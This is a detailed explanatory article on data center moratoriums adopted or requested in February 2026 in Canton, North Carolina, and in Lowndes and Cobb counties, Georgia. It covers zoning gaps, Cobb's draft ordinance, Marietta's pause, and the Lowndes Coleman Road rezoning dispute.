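# Data center pauses in Georgia and North Carolina in February 2026: Cobb County, Lowndes County and Canton

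## What is a data center moratorium, and what happened in the three places?

A data center is a building or campus of networked computers, with their power supply and cooling. A data center moratorium is a temporary legal halt on accepting or approving applications to build one, usually while a local government writes new rules. Canton, a former paper-mill town in the mountains of western North Carolina, adopted a moratorium on February 11, 2026. Residents of Lowndes County, in southern Georgia around the city of Valdosta, asked for one at a town hall on February 17. Cobb County, a suburban county northwest of Atlanta, adopted one on February 24.

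### What a data center is and what it needs

Streaming a video or opening a file stored in "the cloud" uses a server, a computer that holds data or runs programs for other machines. Servers can be housed in anything from an IT closet in an office building to a stand-alone hyperscale facility, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), which the City of Charlotte, North Carolina's largest city, posted as it began its own moratorium. A hyperscale data center is a very large one that usually serves a single big technology company and draws tens to hundreds of megawatts or more. A megawatt (MW) is a unit of electric power.

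Data centers have existed for decades, but for most of that time few people outside the industry thought much about them. Charlotte's staff attributed the recent surge in demand to artificial intelligence, which often needs far more computing power and storage than older software, and to the continued growth of cloud services and internet-connected household devices. Large sites also suit AI, because training a big model uses thousands of processors that constantly exchange data, so it helps to put them side by side.

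FOX 5 Atlanta's *Troup County's 90-day pause on data centers* describes a proposed $9.7 billion campus near LaGrange, in western Georgia, that would cover more than 513 acres and has a target of nearly 600 MW. That is almost 60 times the 10 MW threshold for a "large-scale" data center in a City of Savannah moratorium ordinance. Utilities call a data center this size a large-load customer, meaning a single customer whose demand is big enough to need special terms.

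A developer choosing a data center site looks for electricity above all, then for fiber-optic cable to carry the data, enough land, and often water. Old industrial property can offer all of these. The closed paper mill in Canton left 185 acres with electrical infrastructure, high-flow gas lines, high-speed internet, high-capacity water and sewer service, and a nearby interstate highway, according to Smoky Mountain News' *A hard no to high-tech*.

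Data centers use water mostly for cooling. Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and many data centers remove it by evaporating water. WHQR's *Canton passes a 12-month moratorium on data centers and cryptocurrency mining* (2026) gives researchers' figures of 300,000 to 5 million gallons a day for a typical data center. Differences in cooling design explain much of that range. Closed-loop cooling recirculates the same water instead of evaporating it. DeKalb County's *What is a data center?* notes that some operators also cut their use of drinking water by recycling water unfit to drink.

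The same ordinances often mention cryptocurrency mining, which means running computers around the clock to earn digital currency by doing the calculations that secure it. A mine stores little or no data for outside customers, but to a neighbor or a utility it looks much like a data center because its rows of machines draw a lot of power and need constant cooling.

### How a project gets permission to build

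Cities and counties use zoning to control what people build. They divide land into districts, such as residential, commercial and light industrial, and their codes list the uses allowed in each. A city zones the land inside its limits, and the county zones the unincorporated area, which is the land outside any city.

The next step depends on whether the code already allows the project on that land. If it does, the project is a by-right use and needs no vote of elected officials. Staff check the plans against the code and issue the permits. Cobb County's zoning code dates from 1972 and makes no provision for data centers. An agenda item quoted in East Cobb News' *Cobb extends data center moratorium with code changes coming* likened them to private utilities and warehouses, both of which the county allows by right in its light and heavy industrial districts. On that reading, a company that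 owned industrial land in Cobb could have built a data center without a vote by the county's elected commissioners.

If the code does not allow the project on the site, the developer has to ask for a vote on a rezoning or a special use permit. A rezoning changes which uses are allowed on a piece of land. A special use permit, which Georgia counties often call a special land use permit, approves one project and usually comes with conditions. After either vote, the developer still needs technical approvals, typically a land disturbance permit to clear and grade the site, a building permit, and a certificate of occupancy before anyone can use the finished building.

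The land at issue in Lowndes County shows that these steps can happen at different times. In a March 2026 press release, Lowndes County (2026) said its commissioners had rezoned about 719 acres on Coleman Road on July 8, 2025, from a mix of commercial and conservation zoning to a mix of light manufacturing and conservation. The board attached seven conditions, including a 200-foot undisturbed buffer where the northern and southern edges meet residential districts. Seven of the county's zoning districts allow data centers, including manufacturing.

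A project of that size would still require a Development of Regional Impact study, which Georgia uses to review large projects likely to affect areas beyond the local government's borders. The developer would also have to meet the county's Technical Review Committee, where state and county staff from health, utilities, engineering, fire and other departments set out their requirements, and then obtain permits. The county stressed that the rezoning did not automatically approve a project and that it could still impose conditions on noise, water and power. But the elected board had already voted on the use of the land, and when the press release came out eight months later, nobody had submitted plans for a data center.

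### Where a moratorium acts, and what it leaves alone

Under a moratorium, a local government stops accepting or processing applications for a set period. Troup County's resolution of September 2025 covered nearly every stage of approval. FOX 5 Atlanta reported that data center developers could not apply for a rezoning, a special land use permit, permission to clear land or construct a building, a business license or a certificate of occupancy.

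The approval steps that a moratorium halts determine which projects it stops. A halt on rezonings alone would not affect projects on land that already has the right zoning, such as an industrial parcel in Cobb or the Coleman Road land in Lowndes. Cobb's commissioners halted both new rezoning and new permit applications, according to WSB Radio's *Cobb County approves temporary ban on new data centers*. Lowndes County did not act until August 2026, when it halted permit applications, a step the Coleman Road land had not yet gone through.

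Existing data centers can normally keep operating during a moratorium. DeKalb County (2025), just east of Atlanta, states in its moratorium resolution that nothing in it prevents lawfully operating data centers from continuing. Some places also limit growth at existing sites. In Durham County, North Carolina, the nine-month moratorium of August 2026 bars existing data centers from expanding beyond 100,000 square feet in total, according to Jones (2026), in *Durham Board of County Commissioners Approve Data Center Moratorium*.

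Projects that are far enough along are usually safe too. In Charlotte, developers who had approval before the moratorium began on June 8, 2026 can keep building, and rezonings the council had already adopted stand. This protection is based on the idea of a vested right, a landowner's right to continue under the old rules after the rules change. Savannah's ordinance has a part on vested rights. The section on what a county or town may lawfully pause discusses the legal question of how much a developer must have done to earn that protection.

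A county moratorium also does not apply inside city limits. Cobb's covers only the unincorporated area, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Cobb County temporarily pauses new data center development*, so cities in the county decide for themselves. Marietta, the county seat, adopted its own six-month moratorium in July 2026. It did not cover a pending proposal to convert part of a storage facility into a data center, East Cobb News reported. In November the city extended its moratorium through the end of 2027, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta city extends data center moratorium through end of 2027* (2026). A developer in December 2026 would therefore face different end dates in Marietta and unincorporated Cobb.

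Officials who adopt a moratorium are supposed to use the time to write permanent rules. They might adopt an ordinance like *High Technology Data Center Facilities* (2026), a template for Georgia cities and counties with standards for data center development that protect public health and safety and avoid significant effects on resources and neighboring land. A local government can end its moratorium early once it has adopted its rules. Dougherty County's moratorium, in southwestern Georgia, is set to end on February 27, 2027, unless the board acts sooner or new zoning regulations replace it, according to the county's *County Extends Review Period for Large-Scale Data Centers* (2026).

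Often, though, a moratorium lasts longer than officials first announced because the rules are not ready in time. Dougherty's date was the result of an extension. Charlotte's council approved a 150-day moratorium in June 2026 and in October extended it to as late as October 18, 2027, for a possible total of about 16 months.

### The three cases

| Place | Who acted or asked | Date in 2026 | What they halted or requested | Length | Position in December 2026 |
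|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canton, North Carolina | Board of Aldermen | February 11 | **Enacted:** halt on accepting and processing permit applications for data centers, server farms and cryptocurrency mines | 12 months | Due to end in February 2027 |
| Lowndes County, Georgia | Residents and advocacy groups at a town hall | February 17 | **Requested only:** a public hearing on a moratorium, to slow new data center approvals | None adopted in February | 60-day halt on permit applications adopted August 25; draft ordinance under public comment in November |
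| Cobb County, Georgia | Board of Commissioners | February 24 | **Enacted:** halt on rezoning and permit applications for data centers in the unincorporated area | 180 days, extended by another 180 in August | In force until February 24, 2027 |

Canton's measure is a moratorium with an end date, though news reports have called it a ban and a "hard no". The aldermen passed it unanimously, it applies throughout the town's jurisdiction, and they can lift it at any time. Town staff are to spend the year drafting a lasting ordinance. WHQR reported that no company had concrete plans for the mill site when the board voted, though some had made inquiries. The nearby town of Waynesville did adopt a ban, but on cryptocurrency mining. In November 2023 it changed its land development standards to prohibit mining in every zoning district, with no expiry. It restricted data centers to commercial and industrial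 districts but did not prohibit them. Canton's pause was still in effect in late August 2026, when The Paper's *Hildebran imposes 12-month data center moratorium after months of public concern* listed the town among the North Carolina communities that had acted to slow or stop data centers.

Lowndes County differs from the other two places because its commissioners adopted nothing in February. Three local groups organized the February 17 town hall, which had no power to impose a moratorium. WTXL's *Lowndes County citizens push back on potential data centers during town hall* reported that Hannah Baker of the Sierra Club's Georgia chapter asked there for a public hearing on a moratorium, so that officials could first study the effects on water, power and infrastructure.

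Lowndes County commissioners approved a 60-day moratorium on data center permits on August 25, though residents had called for six months, according to WTXL's *Lowndes County commissioners approve 60-day moratorium on data center permits*. The moratorium would have expired around October 24 unless the board extended it. According to Labrada (2026), in *Lowndes Residents Share Opinions on AI Data Center Ordinance*, the county released a 26-page draft ordinance on November 2, and the commissioners heard public comment on it on November 10. The draft would require data centers to use closed-loop cooling, limit their height to 40 feet, and allow those that are the main use of a property only on industrial land.

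Cobb County's commissioners voted unanimously for a moratorium. *Georgia Moratoria*, an online tracker of such measures, dates the vote to February 24. The draft resolution, which WSB-TV described before the meeting, set the moratorium to last 180 days or until the county amended its ordinance, whichever came first. The county had not amended it by August, when the commissioners added another 180 days, as WSB-TV's *Cobb County commission extends data center moratorium 180 days* (2026) reported. County staff had still given no timetable for the new code, and no one had formally proposed a data center in unincorporated Cobb.

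## Why did Cobb County pause applications when no data center had been proposed there?

Cobb County's commissioners paused data center applications because the county's zoning code would have let a developer build a data center on industrial land without their vote. Developers were already building them on a huge scale elsewhere in metro Atlanta, and the pause gave the county time to write rules before the first application came in.

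### The building boom around Cobb

Metro Atlanta had 2,076 MW of data center capacity under construction in the first half of 2025, some months before Cobb's vote. That was the second-largest amount in North America, according to *Data Center Trends in Georgia and Considerations for Local Communities* (Benoît, 2026), a slide presentation from the Atlanta Regional Commission, the area's planning agency. The capacity figure comes from the real estate firm CBRE. Benoît's rule of thumb is that one megawatt supplies 650 homes, so at full load the sites under construction would draw as much power as about 1.35 million homes.

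Individual projects have also become very large. Benoît puts a small data center today at about 50 MW and the biggest proposals at 1,000 MW or more. The slides also cite the 2025 forecast by Georgia Power, the state's main electric utility, that data centers will account for most of the growth in electricity demand.

Most developers look for large tracts of land, and some of the largest projects in the area are south and southwest of Atlanta. *Georgia Moratoria* lists two in Coweta County, Project Peach on 320 acres and Project Sail on 829 acres. Project Sail would have about 4.34 million square feet of buildings and draw about 900 MW. In Clayton County, just south of the city, officials had approved a Digital Realty site of about 2 million square feet on 97 acres. Cobb is more built up than Coweta and has fewer large open tracts, which may be part of why nobody had proposed a campus there.

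Three metro counties paused applications before Cobb, and all three had data center projects proposed at the time. Douglas County, on Cobb's southwestern border, adopted a 90-day moratorium in March 2025 because so many projects were pending, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. Coweta County adopted a 180-day moratorium in May, only weeks after its board voted three to two to approve the rezoning for Project Peach, a $1 billion campus. DeKalb County then halted new data centers and expansions for 100 days, with a campus of about a million square feet proposed at Ellenwood. *Georgia Moratoria* dates DeKalb's vote to June 25, 2025, while The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) puts it in July. By the time Cobb acted, Coweta had permanent rules and DeKalb was still extending its pause.

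Cobb had no project to respond to, which was fairly common by early 2026. *Georgia Moratoria* had counted 24 moratoriums in the state by the end of April, including five from February 2026. The tracker identified no specific project behind the measure in seven places besides Cobb. Other governments near Cobb did the same later in the year. Cherokee County, to the north, had no ordinance specifically for data centers when it adopted a 30-day moratorium in July, and it added 180 days in August, WSB-TV reported. When the city of Milton paused applications in June, its attorney, Ken Jarrard, told the council that a pause to head off a possible data center was a fairly normal step for a local government, according to the City of Milton's *Council enacts 30-day moratorium on data center-related applications* (2026).

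### What the commissioners halted

The draft resolution cited the spread of data centers across metro Atlanta and the strain they could put on local infrastructure, WSB-TV (2026) reported before the February 24 meeting. With no project to study, it listed general concerns: noise, air pollution from cooling systems and backup generators, an unattractive appearance, and significant effects on power and water utilities. Jessica Guinn, who directs Cobb's community development agency, gave the commissioners a similar list in the summer and said large campuses were the main source of strain on utilities, East Cobb News reported.

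News reports differ on which applications the commissioners halted. FOX 5 Atlanta, whose producer watched the meeting, mentioned only permit applications. WSB Radio reported that they halted both rezoning and permit applications. The draft resolution also covered both, so WSB's report is probably right.

Halting rezonings as well as permits makes little difference for industrial land, where a data center needed permits but no rezoning. It matters more for commercial or residential land. If the commissioners had halted only permits, a developer could have spent the six months getting that land rezoned and then applied for permits as soon as the pause ended. The broader halt still has a smaller loophole, because it covers only rezonings for data centers. An owner could have requested industrial zoning for a warehouse and switched to a data center later.

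The draft resolution limited the halt to unincorporated land. During the 180 days, it would have county staff review the development regulations and land use permit requirements, then propose changes to limit the effects of data centers on nearby property and infrastructure.

The county also paused applications to see what state lawmakers would decide about data centers, according to WSB Radio. Georgia's legislature normally finishes its yearly session by early April, so a pause that ran into August would outlast the session.

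The vote was unanimous, and neither FOX 5 Atlanta nor WSB Radio mentioned any objection from residents or business groups. One likely reason is that no company had an application pending. Owners of industrial land did lose the option of using it for a data center for six months, but with no buyer or project in view, that loss is hard to value.

### The gap in the 1972 code

Benoît notes that local zoning often does not cover data centers because the writers of the code never thought of them. When a developer proposes an unlisted use, staff have to decide which listed use is closest.

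Cobb's staff compared data centers to warehouses and private utilities, both allowed by right on industrial land. The comparison makes some sense because a data center is usually a big, plain building with few people in it, like a warehouse, and is full of electrical equipment, like a utility station. But a data center uses many times more electricity than a warehouse of the same size, and it needs cooling equipment that runs all night and rows of backup generators. Rules written for warehouses therefore do little about most of the harms in the resolution.

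Bulloch County, in southeastern Georgia, interpreted the same omission differently. Its lists of permitted and conditional uses also didn't mention data centers, and its officials wanted time to decide whether to prohibit or regulate them, according to *Georgia Moratoria*. Officials in Covington, east of Atlanta, shared Cobb's worry that data centers counted as a by-right use in industrial zones. Cobb's by-right interpretation comes from staff agenda items from summer 2026 and had not been tested on an actual project, although a developer with industrial land could have made the same argument in February.

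Suppose a company that owned light industrial land in Cobb had applied for a land disturbance permit on Monday, February 23, the day before the vote. On the staff's reading, employees would have treated the project as a warehouse or utility and checked the plans against the district's ordinary rules. The commissioners would not have voted on the project, so they could not have attached conditions such as closed-loop cooling or limits on generator tests.

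A very large project would still have needed a Development of Regional Impact study. Benoît's slides show that in these reviews the Atlanta Regional Commission typically recommends that the water provider examine whether it can meet peak-day demand and require cooling that uses little or no water. The commission does not make the final decision. The company would also have needed an electricity supplier, and Cobb EMC's *Resolution Regarding Extraordinary Large-Load Service Requests* sets out the local cooperative's policy for very large customers.

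On Tuesday night the commissioners halted only new applications. If a company had applied on Monday, staff could presumably have kept working on that application. But the company would next have needed a building permit, and if it had applied for one in May, for example, that application would have been new. Georgia's law of vested rights would then have determined whether Monday's filing protected the whole project.

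A company with commercial or residential land would have gained much less by filing early, because it would have needed a rezoning. The commissioners could have refused the rezoning or attached conditions to it even without a moratorium. So the pause mattered most on industrial land, where the commissioners had no vote.

A moratorium was a sensible way to cover the weeks or months that a careful zoning amendment takes, though it is less clear why Cobb needed a year. The county could instead have closed the gap with a short amendment requiring a special use permit for data centers in the two industrial districts. That would have given the commissioners their vote, and staff could have worked out the details later. But even a short amendment needs public notice and hearings, and a mistake can undo it. *Georgia Moratoria* reports that Jones County, in central Georgia, rescinded the zoning amendments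 it had adopted in September 2025 because of defects in the legal notice.

### The extension and the draft rules

One reason is that Cobb's staff first tied the data center rules to a much broader project. By the time Guinn's agency prepared its summer briefing, it had put the rules into a proposed Unified Development Code. The first 180 days were running out, and the agency planned to ask for an extension at the August 11 meeting, a county spokeswoman told East Cobb News. The extension passed on consent, WSB-TV reported. Boards normally use a consent vote to approve routine items together without debate.

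East Cobb News gives the new end date as February 24, 2027, which does not quite match a 180-day extension. The first 180 days, counted from February 24, 2026, ended on August 23, and another 180 would end on February 19, 2027. If the second period began with the August 11 vote, it would end on February 7, which fits WSB-TV's "at least early February 2027". The county may have counted two six-month periods, since February 24 is exactly one year after the original vote. The difference would matter only to someone trying to file in February 2027.

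On September 4, less than four weeks after the extension, Cobb County distributed a draft ordinance, *2026 Code Amendments* (2026). It would amend the existing zoning chapter, so the county could adopt data center rules without waiting for the Unified Development Code. The draft defines a data center as a facility with large-scale computer systems that store and process data for users elsewhere. It covers only facilities with more than 30,000 square feet of floor space or more than 3 MW of power demand, which excludes an ordinary company's server room.

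The draft's most important change is to require a special use permit for data centers in the light and heavy industrial districts, the only districts in its table of uses where they would be allowed. This would end by-right approval for any data center above the size threshold. The commissioners could reject a project even if it met every other standard in the draft, or approve it with extra conditions.

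Many of those standards correspond to the harms in the February resolution:

| Harm in the February resolution | Main rules in the September draft |
|---|---|
| Noise | At most 65 decibels from 7 a.m. to 11 p.m. and 55 decibels overnight, measured at the property line next to homes |
| Air quality | On-site generators only for emergencies and tests, with tests limited to weekdays between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m. |
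| Appearance | Buildings no higher than 50 feet and in earth tones, with a 200-foot natural buffer next to homes, schools, daycares, churches and parks |
| Water | Closed-loop cooling, a study of peak demand, and the developer to pay for all infrastructure improvements the site needs |
| Power | All regular power from off site, with no limit on megawatts |

The draft is weakest on power. The off-site rule would stop a developer from running its own gas turbines next to a neighborhood, which would help with noise and air quality. But the utility would then have to supply all the data center's power, so the rule wouldn't reduce the strain on the grid that the commissioners had named as a concern.

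The draft also requires lots of 5 to 30 acres, which rules out anything like the 513-acre campus proposed near LaGrange but still allows a large electrical load. Floor area could be up to 0.75 times the lot area, so a 30-acre lot could hold about 980,000 square feet of buildings. At the power density planned for Project Sail in Coweta, a data center of that size would draw roughly 200 MW, well within the hyperscale range.

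Setbacks would reduce the buildable area on many sites. Data center buildings, cooling equipment and generators would have to stay at least 300 feet from any property line next to homes, schools, daycares, churches or parks. On a square 30-acre lot with homes on all four sides, that leaves less than 7 acres to build on. A square 5-acre lot is only about 467 feet across, so with homes on one side and the draft's 100-foot buffer on the other three, the developer would have a strip about 67 feet deep. In practice, lots that small would work only in the middle of an industrial area. The draft also has a 50-foot setback from nonresidential neighbors, which seems to have no effect because the 100-foot buffer is wider.

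Some residents of the region would probably find 300 feet too little. In June 2026, DeKalb's commissioners voted down their own draft, which required 750 feet between a data center and the nearest homes, after at least a dozen residents spoke against it and nobody spoke for it, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DeKalb commission votes against amendment that would regulate data centers* (2026). The two distances are not quite comparable, because Cobb would measure from the property line and a house may stand well back from it.

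Cobb's commissioners discussed the draft at a work session on September 22 but did not vote, and 95.5 WSB's *Cobb County considers changes to housing rules and data center limits* (2026) reported that they expected to act in October. The same amendments would allow small second homes on residential lots, a plan the county withdrew in 2024 after protests. The county scheduled three public hearings and a vote on October 27, according to East Cobb News' *Proposed Cobb code changes include ADUs and data centers*. A November 12 radio report listed Cobb among the places that had paused data centers and did not mention any new county rules, but that is weak evidence that the commissioners had not adopted the draft.

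### Marietta, where a company did apply

The City of Marietta, inside Cobb, did have an applicant. Prime Storage asked the city to rezone a 10-acre commercial property on Powers Ferry Place, near Interstate 75, so it could turn a storage building there into an 18 MW data center, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Marietta weighs concerns over proposed data center*. That capacity is little more than a third of what Benoît calls a small data center. The company said it would serve "mission critical" local purposes, East Cobb News reported.

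The proposed data center drew opposition despite its modest size. When the council took up the request on July 8, opponents filled the chamber and spilled into the lobby, according to Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Marietta City Council tables approval of new data center* (2026). Barriers surrounded the chamber, and one attendee said police had warned people who were chanting that they would be charged with a misdemeanor if they made more noise. Police arrested no one.

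The council postponed its decision on Prime Storage and adopted a moratorium on other applications, according to 95.5 WSB's *Marietta pauses new data center applications through end of year* (2026). In August it approved Prime Storage. The opponents had therefore failed to stop the only data center that had been proposed, though they had won a pause on future proposals.

The council could have stopped Prime Storage without a moratorium by voting against the rezoning the project required. The moratorium had more effect on a site off Bells Ferry Road that was already zoned for a data center. Residents had objected to the idea of a data center there, although no developer had proposed one, according to East Cobb News. That site was in much the same position as Cobb's industrial land.

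In November the council considered ending the moratorium early. The proposal would have confined data centers to heavily industrial areas and required a special use permit for each one, according to 95.5 WSB's *As Georgia communities restrict data centers, one city considers lifting its ban* (2026). Mayor Steve Tumlin argued this would protect residents, because a developer would have to prove to the council that the project would not endanger nearby homes or hotels. He also said the city's utility could not supply a project larger than 20 MW, so the 250 to 500 MW data centers that people feared were "really off the table".

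If Tumlin is right about the utility, Prime Storage is close to the largest data center that Marietta could have, and the moratorium mostly keeps out small ones. This size limit comes from the electrical system, so the city could lose its protection against larger data centers if the utility added capacity. Chuck Clay, the developer's attorney, said that the project would not affect the water supply and that the city would benefit by selling it power at the highest rate it can charge.

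Residents at the November 12 meeting were not persuaded, and the council dropped the plan. It voted unanimously to extend the moratorium from January 1 through December 31, 2027, according to 95.5 WSB's *Marietta City Council unanimously extends data center moratorium through 2027* (2026). Several residents thanked the council but complained that it had not consulted them enough. "You should be asking them," one said of the people of Marietta. A council member agreed that public trust was part of the problem.

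Their preference for a longer pause over Tumlin's stricter rules is easy to understand after August. A special use permit protects neighbors only if the council is willing to deny one, and the council had just approved a project that drew a packed chamber of opponents. A moratorium leaves the council no applications to vote on. But it is temporary, and the council tabled the zoning amendment on the same night, WSB-TV reported. If Marietta wants lasting rules in place when applications reopen, it will have to revisit that amendment or write a new one before the end of 2027.

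## What did Lowndes County residents want paused, and what did they get?

Residents of Lowndes County wanted their commissioners to pause one project, a data center on land off Coleman Road, north of Valdosta. In August 2026, six months after they first asked, they got a 60-day halt on permit applications. It ran out before the county had adopted any data center rules. A year earlier, the commissioners had rezoned the land and so given up their simplest way of refusing the project.

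### The Coleman Road rezoning

The land belongs to Langdale Capital Assets, and Pope Langdale III, a local lawyer and businessman, speaks for the project. The tract covers about 719 acres beside the Foxborough subdivision and runs from Coleman Road across a railroad to the west bank of the Withlacoochee River. In 2025 the company asked the county to rezone the land for light manufacturing. The request described a "large warehouse type campus" and did not name a company that would use the campus, according to WTXL's *Data center debate divides Lowndes County neighbors after town hall*.

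The county's statement lists the old zoning as commercial and conservation. The title of the rezoning case also includes R-1, a residential district, so some of the land may have been residential. WTXL's description of the old zoning as residential therefore seems only partly right.

The request went first to the Greater Lowndes Planning Commission, which advises the county board, on June 30, 2025. Many people spoke against it, and the members recommended approval by four votes to three. According to draft minutes quoted by WWALS, a river protection group for the Suwannee basin, Vice-Chairman Miller asked whether anyone had studied how similar developments affect groundwater. Langdale answered that newer models dealt with this by recycling their cooling water. Commissioner Foreman, who voted no, asked Langdale to confirm that the development was still speculative, and he did.

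An ordinary warehouse has little need for a water cooling system, so Langdale probably already had a data center in mind. The county commissioners heard at their July 7 work session that a data center was a likely use of the property, according to WWALS's *Datacenters meeting, Lowndes County, GA 2026-02-17* (2026). Commissioner Mark Wisenbaker asked about the state's review process for projects with regional effects. The board approved the rezoning the next day, unanimously according to WTXL. Labrada, a student journalist at Valdosta State University, reported the board's vote as four to three, apparently confusing it with the planning commission's vote.

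So the commissioners knew that a data center was likely, but they had no company, design, or water and power figures to judge. The seven conditions they attached would suit almost any industrial park. Lowndes County lists them in its March 2026 statement:

| Condition | What it means for a data center |
|---|---|
| No access from the site to Briarberry Drive or Quail Hollow Circle | Keeps construction and staff traffic off two neighborhood streets |
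| The developer pays for road, water and sewer upgrades that a change in use requires | Does not mention power lines or substations |
| All lots front interior roads | Little effect on a single campus |
| A 200-foot undisturbed buffer on the northern and southern edges next to residential zoning | Puts some distance between homes and machinery |
| Shielded lighting, directed away from homes | Deals with one common complaint about data centers |
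| Neighbors in residential districts must not be able to notice loudspeakers, paging systems or electromagnetic interference | Does not mention cooling fans or generators |
| No correctional facilities, transitional care facilities or kennels with outdoor runs | Leaves data centers allowed |

The last condition shows that the board was willing to exclude particular uses. The board could have excluded data centers, or allowed them only with limits on water use and fan noise. Those limits would have applied to any later buyer of the land.

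Neighbors saw that problem at the time. Jeff Ford, who lives on Briarberry Drive, said that they appreciated the Langdale family's concern for the area, but that nothing prevented a sale to someone who cared less. In February 2026 Langdale confirmed that he planned to sell the land outright.

### What the public knows about the project

The buyer would be DC BLOX, a data center company backed by venture capital. Langdale named it at the town hall on February 17, 2026, more than seven months after the rezoning. WWALS noted that the company claimed 17 locations on its website, with a map of the cities and counties but no further details. That made it hard for residents to find an existing DC BLOX site and ask its neighbors about it.

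Langdale relayed promises from DC BLOX's chief executive of closed-loop cooling, minimal water from the county's utilities, and up to 400 jobs. Neither Langdale nor the company appears to have made public the number and size of the buildings it wants or how many megawatts they would draw. Without knowing the power demand in particular, nobody can say much about the likely noise, the number of backup generators or the new power lines.

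The whole tract is 720 acres, though news reports often call the project a "720-acre data center". Part of the tract remains in conservation zoning, and buffers take up more of it. Langdale told the planning commission that the part east of the railroad would need a new way in before anyone could develop it, because trains often stand on the track. The usable area is smaller than 720 acres but could still hold a very large campus.

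Lowndes Citizens Against Data Centers (LCAD) formed in December 2025 to oppose the project. Its organizers include Michael Noll, an environmental activist and former Valdosta State professor, and Joel Dion, a Foxborough resident who lost his previous home in Hurricane Helene. Dion was deciding whether to buy a house in the neighborhood and didn't know what would be next to it.

WWALS is a second source of opposition and the source of much of the public record. John Quarterman, its riverkeeper, is also part of the Lowndes Area Knowledge Exchange, which films county meetings and posts the agendas and documents. He is an opponent, but readers can check many of his claims against the minutes and videos. WWALS also receives money from the other side. Langdale and Joe Brownlee of Georgia Power both pointed out at the town hall that their companies sponsor it, and Quarterman replied in his account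 that donations do not affect its advocacy.

### The arguments in February

Gary Wisenbaker, the brother of Commissioner Mark Wisenbaker, argued for data centers in the *Valdosta Daily Times* on February 9, in a piece titled "Data centers, done right, can work for Georgia". He wrote that data centers are long-term investments of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and that once built they support local tax bases for decades.

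Eight days later, Amy Sharma of Science for Georgia answered him at the town hall. In her slides, which WWALS posted as *Data Centers in Valdosta Area* (2026), she quotes his passage on long-term investment and labels it "just false!" Quarterman also warned against depending on an industry that could shrink quickly if someone found a cheaper way to run AI. As an example of an unreliable promise, WWALS cites an applicant in nearby Irwin County who promised tens of millions of dollars in yearly taxes and withdrew the application the next week. The withdrawal is a good reason not to budget for a data center before construction starts, but it doesn't refute Wisenbaker's claim, which was about data centers that already exist.

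The two sides agreed on some points. Sharma's slides credit Wisenbaker with sound advice: put data centers in the right places, require full disclosure and planning at the start, and hold developers responsible for infrastructure. She would add long-term contracts and a plan for closing the site. The Coleman Road rezoning did not meet the full disclosure requirement, because the board approved it without a named company or a site plan.

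Sharma and Hannah Baker, who asked for the hearing on a moratorium, both had concerns beyond this site. Sharma said that well-paid lobbyists influence the officials who set electricity rates, while nobody represents ordinary customers. Students in the audience said they had looked for people with a good experience of living near a data center and found none. That is weak evidence, because satisfied neighbors have little reason to post about their experience, but neither Langdale nor DC BLOX had offered an example.

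Langdale told the audience that he would never have started the project if he thought it was bad for the community. He said the 400 jobs would pay an average of $135,000 a year, more than any business with that many jobs had ever paid in the area. He also said the tax revenue would probably let local governments eliminate property taxes.

The county's own figures make that last claim look unlikely. Staff presented them on August 25, the night of the moratorium vote, according to the captions in Red Tape Recordings' *LCBOC CM 8 25 26* (2026). The county had $5.7 billion of taxable property and expected to collect about $27.2 million from its general levy. To raise the same amount at the same rate, a data center would need an assessed value of about $5.5 billion, nearly as much as everything now on the tax roll. Assessed value is 40% of market value, so the buildings and equipment would have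 to be worth almost $14 billion. By comparison, the proposed campus of nearly 600 MW near LaGrange is priced at $9.7 billion.

Even then, the county would be replacing only its own levy, which is about 22 cents of each property tax dollar outside the city. The county schools receive 57 cents. The owner of a $200,000 house with a homestead exemption pays about $367 a year for the county levy. A large data center could still cut tax bills noticeably if the county did not grant it generous tax breaks.

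### Groundwater and flooding at the site

Langdale said that closed-loop cooling would prevent any problem for the water table or the aquifer. If DC BLOX uses it, he is probably right about the quantity of water. Georgia Water Planning gives a typical range of 5,000 to 50,000 gallons a day for closed-loop systems, while other designs can use millions. But Langdale, who intends to sell the land, made the promise verbally at a meeting, and Quarterman asked for the cooling system's specifications.

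Opponents also worried about pollution, which closed-loop cooling does not rule out. George Fisher, a former geologist who lives near the site, said his main concern was whether the water would stay safe to drink, according to WTXL's *Lowndes County residents continue to push back on proposed AI data center*. In June he spoke to the commissioners about sinkholes. The Valdosta area lies over limestone, and a sinkhole can carry a spill quickly from the surface to the groundwater. A data center campus may store a lot of diesel for its generators, and WWALS has asked which chemicals the cooling loop would contain and how the operator would dispose of them. A site plan with details of storage and drainage could answer most of these questions.

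A badly drained campus could also worsen flooding in the Foxborough subdivision and along the Withlacoochee, because large roofs and parking lots shed rain much faster than woods do. Creeks that drain the subdivision cross the property before they reach the river. Langdale Park lies across the river from the property, and Gretchen Quarterman, a founder of WWALS, told the planning commission in 2025 that the park floods chronically. Residents could defeat the data center and still face this risk, because the rezoning allows other large buildings on the land, and a warehouse campus of the same size would have much the same effect.

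Fisher preferred moving the project elsewhere and suggested Echols County, a thinly populated county to the east. He said of Coleman Road, "There's too many people around here." Moving the project would spare Foxborough, but Echols also has groundwater to protect.

### From the open letter to the August vote

LCAD members planned to press their case at the county commission's regular meeting on February 24. The board canceled it, citing "a lack of agenda items requiring attention", Labrada reported. Cobb's commissioners adopted their moratorium that evening.

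LCAD then put its demands in an open letter on March 6, according to Labrada's *Lowndes Residents Urge the County for Transparency*. LCAD wanted a moratorium until the county had a data center ordinance, the company had signed a community benefit agreement, and officials had addressed residents' concerns about pollution, electricity bills and the effect on Foxborough. A community benefit agreement is a contract in which a developer makes specific promises to the people around a project. The letter also asked for a joint committee of residents and officials.

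The county replied publicly three days later that nobody had submitted plans or requested permits, and that it had not decided whether to allow data centers. It agreed that its general standards for light manufacturing were "not adequate" for data centers. Staff were collecting other counties' experiences, and the county planned to visit existing sites. Dion was grateful for the reassurance but noticed that the county had not mentioned the joint committee. He also wanted to know whom officials were talking to and what they had read.

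The county said, in effect, that it didn't need a moratorium yet because a developer would first have to meet with the staff-led Technical Review Committee, where the county could add requirements. This offered less protection than it seemed to. Labrada had written that the project still needed the board's approval, but the steps in the county's statement do not include another board vote. The committee would also have had only general standards to apply, plus any extra requirements staff could persuade or compel the company to accept.

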